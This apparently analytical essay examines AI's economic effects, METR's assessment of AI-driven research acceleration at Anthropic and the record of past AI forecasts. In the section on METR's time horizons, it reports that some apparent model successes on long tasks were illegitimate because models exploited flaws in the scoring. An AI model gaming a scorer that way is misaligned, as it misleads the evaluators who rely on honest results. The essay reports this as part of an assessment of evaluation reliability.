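X is the code that comes in and H is the human effort spent on it, and both start at 1. The exponent −3 is 1 − 1/0.25. Doubling X alone raises output by 21%, and multiplying it by ten raises output by 26%. Any more code would add only a fraction of a percentage point. If X and H both double, output doubles. A forecast from this model therefore depends on whether AI takes over the human stages, as it began to do with review at He and colleagues' company.

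The extra software has attracted few extra users so far. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in three of four large marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them. The marketplace data also leave out software that companies build for themselves. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) similarly finds that public software activity has increased since coding agents arrived, but it does not establish how much of the resulting software is usable.

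The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of its effect. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but increased developers' output of online code by only 3.6%.

### Fast-growing revenue, slow-growing profit

The companies that sell AI are growing much faster than the number of firms that use it. The share of American firms that told the US Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (both August 2026). In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey reports that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion are scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms that report any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

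OpenAI's annualised revenue, by contrast, rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News (*OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*). By September 2026 it was nearing $70 billion, according to unnamed sources cited by Axios (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by August 2026, according to a single source cited by Reuters (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*). None of these figures is audited. Annualised revenue also extends a recent rate of sales to a whole year, so it can exceed what a fast-growing company earned over the past twelve months.

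Even if the revenue figures are right, they are compatible with the surveys, because AI companies' revenue measures what customers spend on AI rather than what they produce with it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Anthropic's Claude Code rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold. Anthropic's sales to such a customer would grow far faster than the customer's output. The Census figure would not change at all, because it counts a firm once however much AI the firm uses.

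McKinsey's 37% is also a share of firms, not a dollar amount, so the effect on profit could be growing among those same firms. Firms may also pass some of the benefit to customers as lower prices because of competition. Under the J-curve, firms pay for reorganisation before they profit from it.

The sums are also still small compared with the economy. The latest figures for OpenAI and Anthropic total about $135 billion a year. Even if all that revenue came from American customers, it would be less than half a percent of US output, which is more than $30 trillion. Revenue growth is good evidence that customers want more AI, but much weaker evidence of how much more they produce.

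### Whether AI will spread faster than electricity

AI is spreading faster than electric motors did, by the Census measure. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, so the odds of adoption are doubling about every 22 months, compared with roughly every five years for motors. At AI's current rate, half of firms would use it by about the end of 2029. But the comparison overstates AI's relative speed, because a firm that uses a chatbot for one task counts fully, while the historical figures measure the share of factory power that came from motors. Rounding in the two percentages alone could put the doubling time for AI anywhere from 18 to 30 months.

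AI is easier to access than electricity was, since an office worker needs only a browser. By 2026 more than 70% of developers reported using AI daily, according to a survey that He and colleagues cite. Suppliers can also deliver an improved model to every customer at once, whereas a better motor helped only the factories that bought it. Trying AI is also cheap, but a low price doesn't guarantee adoption. CheXNet is free and runs on a single consumer graphics card, but hospitals did not replace their radiologists with it.

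A company can reorganise quickly when it controls the entire process. Mousa notes that machines make 94% of content-moderation decisions at Facebook and 98% at Instagram. The software company doubled its pull requests in ten months. But it was unusually keen on AI and its product was already software, and its older code showed little gain.

Better models do not automatically reduce liability. Someone has to pay when a diagnosis is wrong, and insurers fear that one faulty program could harm many patients at once. Suppliers can sometimes solve this by accepting the risk. Digital Diagnostics, which makes an autonomous test for diabetic eye disease, promises to reimburse clinics for damages if its software makes a mistake when used as approved. That makes adoption possible, but only for a narrow test with strict conditions on the patient and the photographs.

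Automating physical work involves delays that software updates cannot remove. Waymo had to put cars on the road and add cities one by one, and it still serves only some cities. Even if AI could make a robot work as well as a skilled worker, manufacturers would still have to build the robots, and customers would have to buy them and make room for them.

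## Whether AI is speeding up its own improvement

The obstacles that slow the adoption of AI in hospitals and factories are weakest inside the companies that build it, where staff use new models to do AI research. If better models make that research faster, progress will speed up, and forecasters who extend the old trend will predict each new level of capability too late. They could also predict the next levels too early if they extend a faster recent trend that had some other, short-lived cause.

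### One step or a rising slope

METR estimates that Anthropic's capability index, the AECI, has been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), who refitted the recent trend, reports that it is 29 points a year on METR's chart. The earlier rate was therefore about 15 points a year.

The table rounds these rates to 15 and 30 points a year and projects growth in three ways. In the first row, the rate returns to 15. In the second, it stays at 30 after doubling once. In the third, each point gained adds half a point a year to the rate, which roughly matches the past year, when Anthropic gained about 30 points and the rate rose by 15. The gain after t years in the third row is 60 × (e^(t/2) − 1).

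| Assumption | Gain after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Slope after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the old slope | 15 | 30 | 45 | 15 a year |
| One step to 30 | 30 | 60 | 90 | 30 a year |
| Slope rises with the level | 39 | 103 | 209 | 134 a year |

A level 45 points above today's is three years away at the old slope, 18 months away after a single step up in the slope, and 13 months away if the slope keeps rising. For a level 90 points above today's, the waits are six years, three years and 22 months. The single step halves the wait for both levels. A slope that keeps rising shortens the remaining wait by about a quarter for the nearer level and almost two fifths for the farther one.

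The growth in the third row cannot continue for long. If five index points go with one doubling of the 80% time horizon, a gain of 209 points would lengthen Claude Mythos Preview's from four hours to more than a billion years. Either that relationship or the compounding has to fail well before then. Other rules for how the slope grows also fit the past year equally well. If the slope doubled with every 30 points, instead of rising by 15, the formula would reach infinity in about 17 months. We can't tell from one observed doubling which of these rules applies, or whether any does.

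### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

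METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is the growth of the AECI. The 95% interval for that growth is 22 to 42 points a year, or 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier rate of 15. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic progressed as much on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

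The 95% interval covers only some of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures are understated, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

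METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration at the time of the assessment. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. If AI caused 80% of the extra growth, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR was told that AI mostly assists researchers and makes few fully autonomous contributions, but it saw signs that this would soon change.

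METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress over the next 12 months. It found no significant ones in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors). METR was not confident in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. Failing to find a bottleneck in eleven weeks is some evidence that none is close, but it is a weak basis for extending the trend by three years.

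Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR writes that it "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Bot Mutiny says the material METR saw but could not describe included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The benchmark result also depends partly on three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October, according to the Indian Express.

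METR lists several reasons its estimate could be wrong, translated in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. The AECI consists mostly of tasks whose answers are easy to verify, so it may overstate progress on other work. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary growth afterwards look like an acceleration. The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates appeared to have risen further in recent months and the AECI has sometimes understated how much AI's real-world effects were growing.

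The process also had problems. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, and one member of METR's team had declined a job offer from the company. METR disclosed both, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the team member's work. Neither problem affects the benchmark scores much, but the scores would be more convincing if outsiders could recalculate them.

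### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling the overall pace takes far more than doubling researchers' productivity. She now works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

She first argues that if AI speeds up only the methods and not the growth of physical computation, methods must improve more than twice as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. She estimates 2.5 to 3 times as fast, but uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. She then adds that researchers also need computation for experiments. In a simple economic model that gives labour and experiments equal weight, the speed of progress on methods rises with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to become four to nine times as productive to make methods improve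 two to three times as fast.

We can turn this around and ask what a given gain in productivity would achieve. Epoch AI's growth rates were fivefold a year for training compute and about threefold for methods. On a logarithmic scale, compute then contributes about 0.6 of total growth and methods 0.4. If AI multiplies researchers' labour by L, the overall pace is:

pace = 0.6 + 0.4 × √L

| Researchers' labour multiplied by | Methods improve | Overall pace |
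|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times as fast | 1.2× |
| 4 | 2 times as fast | 1.4× |
| 10 | 3.2 times as fast | 1.9× |
| 12 | 3.5 times as fast | 2.0× |

To double Anthropic's pace, AI would therefore have had to make researchers roughly ten times as productive. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to doubt that AI caused the doubling. The tenfold figure depends on the weights, but they would have to change a lot before a twofold gain in productivity could double the pace.

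Anthropic's staff report gains of that size. The Indian Express gives an average gain of about 12 times for users of the best internal model, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. These numbers come from informal polls on Slack. METR considered them very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because people answered with little effort and one person's gain does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. Scepticism is also warranted because developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

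Other estimates are lower. Anthropic stated that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. He assumed the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with him. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered even a fourfold gain very unlikely, meaning a gain worth as much as having every employee do four hours' work in each hour without AI. If that judgement was right, the gain must have grown at least 2.5-fold in six months to reach Cotra's figure of ten.

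In her last step, Cotra considers how long a faster pace can last. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so each further improvement takes more work. Before AI helped much, companies offset this by hiring people and buying chips. To sustain a doubled pace without buying chips faster, they need labour to grow faster too. Hiring can't provide that, so AI's contribution must keep growing. She therefore puts today's productivity gain at about ten, above her initial range of four to nine.

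A one-time boost from AI therefore wouldn't naturally produce a single permanent step. At 30 points a year, ten points take four months. Suppose the next ten need 1.3 times as much work, and experiment compute keeps up with labour. If the last ten made AI good enough to raise total research labour 1.5-fold, the next ten take about 3.5 months and progress accelerates. If labour rises only 1.2-fold, they take 4.3 months and progress slows. AI is still helping more than before, but the feedback is too weak to sustain itself. Cotra thinks the feedback could compound very quickly, and her naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation assumes that productivity gains keep outpacing the growing difficulty, which no published data establish.

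### Other explanations for the faster growth

A step in the chart may come from one unusually strong model. thezvi acknowledges that the public models alone are consistent with a jump when Mythos Preview arrived and the same rate of progress before and after. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, after Mythos Preview, it placed the model only about one point above the old trend line and Mythos almost six points above it. The unreleased models make a jump alone much less plausible. But dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the data quite well. That slope is about 25 points a year, compared with METR's 29, so a three-year forecast would be about 12 points lower. This is one reader's quick refit of a few points, but it illustrates how much a forecast depends on the shape chosen before fitting.

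Progress has also accelerated before for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI found that, across all developers, reasoning models brought a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast as that of other models. It warned that several other curves also fitted the data well, so it could not determine a precise growth rate. If a new training method can speed up progress this much, faster progress alone is not evidence that AI is improving itself.

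Naam accepts that Anthropic has accelerated but thinks much of the acceleration came from catching up. A company that is behind can improve faster than the leader by adopting methods that already work, but only until it draws level. METR's lower figure for all developers fits this explanation. At 1.4 times the old rate, the best models would gain about 21 points a year, or 63 in three years instead of 87. Catching up explains the internal models of summer and autumn 2026 less well, because Anthropic was among the leaders by then. Naam also objects more broadly that task lengths in OpenAI's internal records have not grown as fast as the benchmarks imply.

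According to Naam's summary, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. This leaves open how much of the gain came from AI. The conflict with METR's view is smaller than it seems, because METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute. Staff, data and computation for experiments could still have grown faster. Money spent on running AI agents may also count as an input in one account and as AI's contribution in the other.

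The two explanations nevertheless lead to different forecasts. If spending is causing the faster progress, it will last only as long as investors keep increasing their spending. If AI is causing it, each new model may speed up progress further without a matching increase in the budget.

The timing counts somewhat against AI as the main cause. METR dates the acceleration from October 2025 but thinks other causes mattered a lot at first, with AI's share growing later. If the slope has stayed near 30 throughout, those other causes must have weakened as AI's contribution grew. That could happen if, for example, a new training method gave most of its benefit early. Cotra notes that METR's reasons for attributing today's pace to AI are among the redacted material, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure.

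### What Anthropic said before and after

Anthropic's estimates rose over the year, and outside reviewers thought several of them too cautious. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found the supporting evidence inadequate. Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before being able to automate all of it. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported the eightfold increase in code per engineer, but added that the figure "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

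In the risk report it published in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. It was more hesitant in a private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate there was slightly under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR judged that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

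Anthropic's safety policy uses a factor of two as a threshold, although the difference between 1.97 and 2 has no scientific importance. Cotra describes the threshold as met when progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

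Later estimates were closer to METR's. Anthropic's technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model gave an acceleration of 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Anthropic stated in its share prospectus in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, replied on the day METR published. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, though it was hard to say by how much. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He also promised a report in the coming weeks with Anthropic's own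 analysis of its pace and where it stands against the threshold. His second reason for the redactions is plausible, but it also means Anthropic will want to publish less of the evidence of acceleration as that evidence becomes more convincing.

### Telling a step from compounding

The next few models will not show whether AI is speeding up its own improvement. In the first table, compounding is only two points ahead of the single step after six months, and by dprkay's reading of METR's chart, two pairs of Anthropic models with the same date differ by 1.6 or 1.7 points. After a year, compounding gives a gain of 39 points, still within the range of 22 to 42 that METR's interval allows for the present slope. In the second year it gives 64 points against 30, a difference too large to be noise, provided that the benchmarks still contain enough hard tasks to measure it.

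Researchers could find out sooner by comparing the index's slope with the factors that drive it. If AI's help to researchers keeps growing while the index still rises by about 30 points a year, the growing difficulty of new discoveries is offsetting the gain, and the acceleration was a one-time increase in the slope. If methods improve faster with each generation of models while training compute, experiment compute and staff grow at the same rate as before, the growth is compounding. If the slope falls back towards 15 even as AI improves, that would mean that the feedback is too weak or that the original cause was temporary. Anthropic already has much of the data for this comparison, including the estimates of algorithmic progress that it redacted from METR's assessment.

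## How earlier forecasts turned out

Some forecasts of AI progress are now old enough to compare with what happened. A forecast made from the trend also needs a baseline for comparison, and the simplest is a forecast that nothing will change.

### METR's trend tested on a later model

Kwa and colleagues published their doubling time of 207 days in 2025. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February that year, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts its 50% horizon at 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later, on 5 February 2026. If the trend had continued from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon by then would have been:

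60 × 2^(346/207) = 191 minutes

METR measured about 12 hours, so the horizon had doubled roughly every 97 days.

| Forecast for 5 February 2026 | Predicted horizon | Measured ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|
| No change since Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 min | 12 |
| Doubling every 207 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 191 min | 3.8 |
| Doubling every 143 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 321 min | 2.2 |
| Doubling every 207 days from o3 | 325 min | 2.2 |

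Kwa and colleagues found the 143-day rate for models from 2024 alone. The last row starts from OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, which they had already noted was above the long-run trend.

The trend forecast was much better than the forecast of no change, but it predicted less than half of the doublings that occurred. The 95% interval for the doubling time, 166 to 240 days, gives a predicted horizon of 2.7 to 4.2 hours. The interval for Opus 4.6's horizon starts at 5.3 hours, so the ranges don't overlap. This comparison ignores the uncertainty in the starting horizon, for which METR gave a range of 32 to 106 minutes.

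The two measurements are also not quite comparable, because the 12 hours includes the correction of March 2026 and the 60 minutes, from METR's January table, does not. METR first reported about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, according to Metavert. With both figures uncorrected, the doubling time is 90 days instead of 97, so the correction hardly affects the result.

Other problems could matter more, and most of them would mean the 12-hour estimate is too high. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that Opus 4.6's horizon falls to 7 hours 11 minutes if only the private tasks count, though that is still more than twice what the trend predicted. METR had human timings for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Metavert reports that on these long tasks, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate,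 for instance because the model had exploited a flaw in the scoring.

The trend did much better at 80% success. In their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 204 days at that level. Extending that trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes gives 49 minutes for February 2026. METR measured 70 minutes, with an interval of 27 to 170. The forecast and the measurement are based on different versions of the task suite, so the match may be partly luck.

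*WeirdML Time Horizons* uses a language model to estimate how long people would need for a separate set of machine-learning tasks. Horizons on those tasks rose from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 to 38 hours for Opus 4.6, doubling every 4.8 months (about 146 days). This supports the finding that progress was faster than one doubling every 207 days, but not that it was as fast as one every 97 days.

Forecasts that assume no change can also fail badly outside software. Import AI (2026) describes Anthropic's tests of whether its models could get a four-legged robot to do a series of tasks. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not do any of them, and people working with the model took 181 minutes. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 did all but one on its own in under ten minutes. This is one set of tasks, reported by the company that sells the model, so it illustrates the point but does not establish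 a trend.

### Jacob Steinhardt's contest

METR's forecast came from a formula. Researchers have also collected people's forecasts through contests with money or reputation at stake. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned one on the platform Hypermind. About 60 to 70 participants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks in June of each of the next four years.

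| Benchmark | Median forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

When the contest began, the best score on MATH was 6.9%. The participants expected it to reach 52% in 2025, which Steinhardt thought was surprisingly high. Google's Minerva model nearly reached that score three years early. The results for MATH and MMLU were both outside the participants' 90% intervals. Progress was slower than they expected on the altered images, which tested robustness rather than skill.

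Forecasters had hardly any trend to extend for MATH, because researchers had published the benchmark that year and tested only a few models on it. They had to guess from the current scores, and since those were below 10%, most people guessed that the problems would stay hard for years. The MATH result was therefore not a failure of trend extrapolation.

Forecasters did better once they had seen the first surprise. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) compared forecasts made in 2022 with the June 2023 scores of 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Both scores were well within the ranges forecast by Steinhardt and Metaculus, a public forecasting site. He ranked Metaculus and himself first, then AI experts, then superforecasters (generalists with a strong record in forecasting tournaments), and Hypermind last. His ranking of the experts and superforecasters was provisional because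 they had forecast scores for 2024, not 2023. The experts also had an advantage, since many superforecasters seem to have made their first forecasts without knowing about Minerva.

### Experts, superforecasters and the public

Those experts and superforecasters were taking part in a larger 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, which had 169 participants. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the results. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened.

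| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more than experts. Over all the questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. A general belief that technology moves fast would have produced the experts' results in both fields, so their better scores on AI may not reflect a better understanding of it.

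A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants. The institute gives a single score for all subjects, so we can't tell from it whether the public also underestimated AI.

The tournament's results make it hard to choose between forecasting from the present state and forecasting from the trend. Individual participants did not beat either of two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, and both rules do well on those. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

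In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a panel called LEAP, with 339 experts who answer new questions about AI roughly every month. It has not run long enough for a comparable accuracy check, but in 2026 the institute wrote in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

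### A survey that also asked about effects

People who follow AI closely and expect rapid change predicted AI's test scores well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey of 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. Most had heard about the survey from AI Digest, a newsletter about AI progress, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

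| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. The model raised the best score to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath, which made those two benchmarks easier to forecast for participants who answered late. The median forecasts were close on four of the five benchmarks but 20 points too low on Cybench, where some participants had expected companies to avoid publishing scores that made their models look dangerous.

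The survey's forecasts of AI's effects were much worse, with errors in both directions. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the result was $30.4 billion. Participants expected the share of Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem to rise from less than half a percent to 2%, but it reached only about 0.6%.

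An outdated starting figure explains about half of the revenue error. Over a period this short, it can matter as much as a wrong growth rate. The survey gave a figure of $4.7 billion, part of which dated from August 2024, and the median forecast was 3.4 times that. The same multiple of the true figure at the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion, would have been almost $22 billion. The rest of the error came from the growth rate, because revenue grew 4.8-fold in the year.

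Participants who expected human-level machines before 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later. This isn't very surprising, because people can forecast the same benchmark score and disagree about what it will mean. Epoch mentions Eli Lifland, an author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who expects human-level machines much later. They disagree largely about how much closer benchmark gains bring AI to doing everyone's work, so a contest about benchmark scores can't settle which of them is right.

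### Predictions from people who expected fast progress

Schrittwieser predicted that models would be able to "autonomously work for full days (8 working hours)" by mid-2026. On METR's tasks, this held at a 50% success rate but not at 80%. The wording could also mean that the model itself runs for eight hours, and the evidence for that reading is anecdotal but favourable. One Useful Thing's *The twilight of the chatbots* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 worked alone for 14 hours, at a cost of $251, on a software package that would have taken a human engineer between two and 17 weeks. Because Schrittwieser didn't specify a success rate, his prediction can fairly be called either correct or not yet correct.

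He also predicted that before the end of 2026 a model would "match the performance of human experts across many industries". He was extrapolating from results on GDPval, and on that test the prediction came true early. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that judges rated GPT-5.2's work at least as good as a professional's in 70.9% of comparisons. The prediction looks much weaker as a claim about jobs, since none of the six models in Hong's trial at Epoch AI met the standard for an employee.

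In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, whose forecast in *Biological Anchors* now looks much too slow, made new forecasts for five kinds of work. For each, she named one task she thought AI had an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one she gave a 20% chance. She scored her forecasts in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

| Kind of work | 80% task | 20% task |
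|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Pokémon, as well as a ten-year-old: done | Slay the Spire 2, like a practised top player: not yet |
| Logistics | A child's birthday party: unclear | A wedding with 100 guests: far off |
| Video | A coherent four-minute film: close | A ten-minute film of festival standard: not yet |
| Designing games | A simple visual novel: probably done | A game as good as a named classic: not yet |
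| Mathematics | The hardest 2026 Olympiad problem: done | A paper fit for a top journal: arguably done |

Cotra judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics well ahead and logistics roughly on schedule. She noted that she had chosen tasks that are easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI. The gap between mathematics and logistics fits the earlier evidence that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer, although five pairs of tasks are too few to establish a pattern.

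Cotra's forecasts of measured capability for 2026 were more accurate on some measures than on others. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (March 2026), she called her January forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. She had expected the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index to rise from 154 to 169 by the end of the year, and GPT-6 Astra's 166 in September was only slightly ahead of that pace.

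Daniel Kokotajlo's essay *What 2026 Looks Like* is the most admired long-range forecast. He wrote it in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and predicted that many people would use chatbots, that intellectuals would dismiss them as shallow, and that a frenzy of investment would follow. For 2026 he wrote that "the age of the AI assistant has finally dawned". AI assistants arrived a little sooner than he predicted. He was further off on the board game Diplomacy, which he expected AI to play at expert level in 2025. Meta's Cicero program ranked in the top tenth of human players in an online league in 2022.

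His forecasts of AI's effects have been less accurate. He expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into territories, each with its own political line. Some of that may be happening, but far less than he described, and he gave no measure for scoring the forecast. He got the order of the technical steps mostly right without fitting trends to most of them, so the essay is better evidence for reasoning carefully about the causes of progress than for extrapolating trends.

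Bold predictions that failed are easier to forget. *2025 in AI predictions* collects a number of them with their original wording. Elon Musk said that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year", meaning 2025, a prediction the collection grades as mostly false. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous open questions in mathematics, in 2025, but none did. Musk's dates for self-driving cars and Geoffrey Hinton's for radiologists were also too early.

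### Predictions from sceptics

Sceptics have made fewer predictions with a date and a number. The clearest is the superforecasters' estimate of a 2.3% chance that AI would win the Olympiad medal, which was badly wrong. Ge and colleagues' forecast that METR's time horizon would level off at a few hours was also badly wrong, although they offered it only as a possibility.

On January 1, 2025, Gary Marcus published a list of predictions for the year. One was "We will not see artificial general intelligence this year", and by most definitions he was right. He also predicted that AI agents would get endless publicity but remain "far from reliable" except perhaps in very narrow uses. At the end of 2025 the best models had an 80% horizon of about an hour, which supports him, but by then many programmers were using agents every day. He didn't say whether programming counts as a very narrow use, so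 it's unclear whether this prediction was right.

His most specific forecast is still unresolved. In 2022 he offered Musk a bet of $100,000 that AI would not be able to do three of five things in 2029. They include cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, reliably writing more than 10,000 lines of faultless code from a plain description, and translating any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can verify. Of these, the last is now the most likely to prove him wrong. Cotra reports that by August 2026 AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and that formal proof checkers had verified them. Translating any published proof is still a broader task than proving selected results.

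Sceptics who forecast AI's effects have a better record so far. Radiologists kept their jobs, self-driving cars were late, and the economic statistics of May 2026 looked ordinary. But a prediction that nothing dramatic will happen by a given year is usually right, even shortly before something does. Sceptics would deserve more credit for these successes if they had also said how much change to expect, and by when.

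### How the dates in *AI 2027* moved

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025 and have revised their forecasts repeatedly since. The revisions are hard to follow because they concern different milestones. One is a superhuman coder, or an automated coder in their later work, which can do all of a leading AI company's programming. Another is a superhuman AI researcher, which can do the whole job of the best human researchers, including deciding what to investigate, and should therefore arrive no earlier than the coder.

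| Date of forecast | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | March 2027 in the scenario |
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding | About three years later than in their earlier model |
| April 2026 | Full automation of coding | Earlier than in December |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The scenario's dates were never the average of its authors' forecasts. Epoch AI notes that Lifland's median for human-level AI was around 2031 at one point after publication. Anyone who compares the scenario's 2027 with a later median will therefore overestimate how much the authors' views changed.

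Early in 2026, the AI 2027 team graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They estimated that measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. AI 2027 predicted a superhuman coder in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, this would take about 35 months, moving the date to March 2028.

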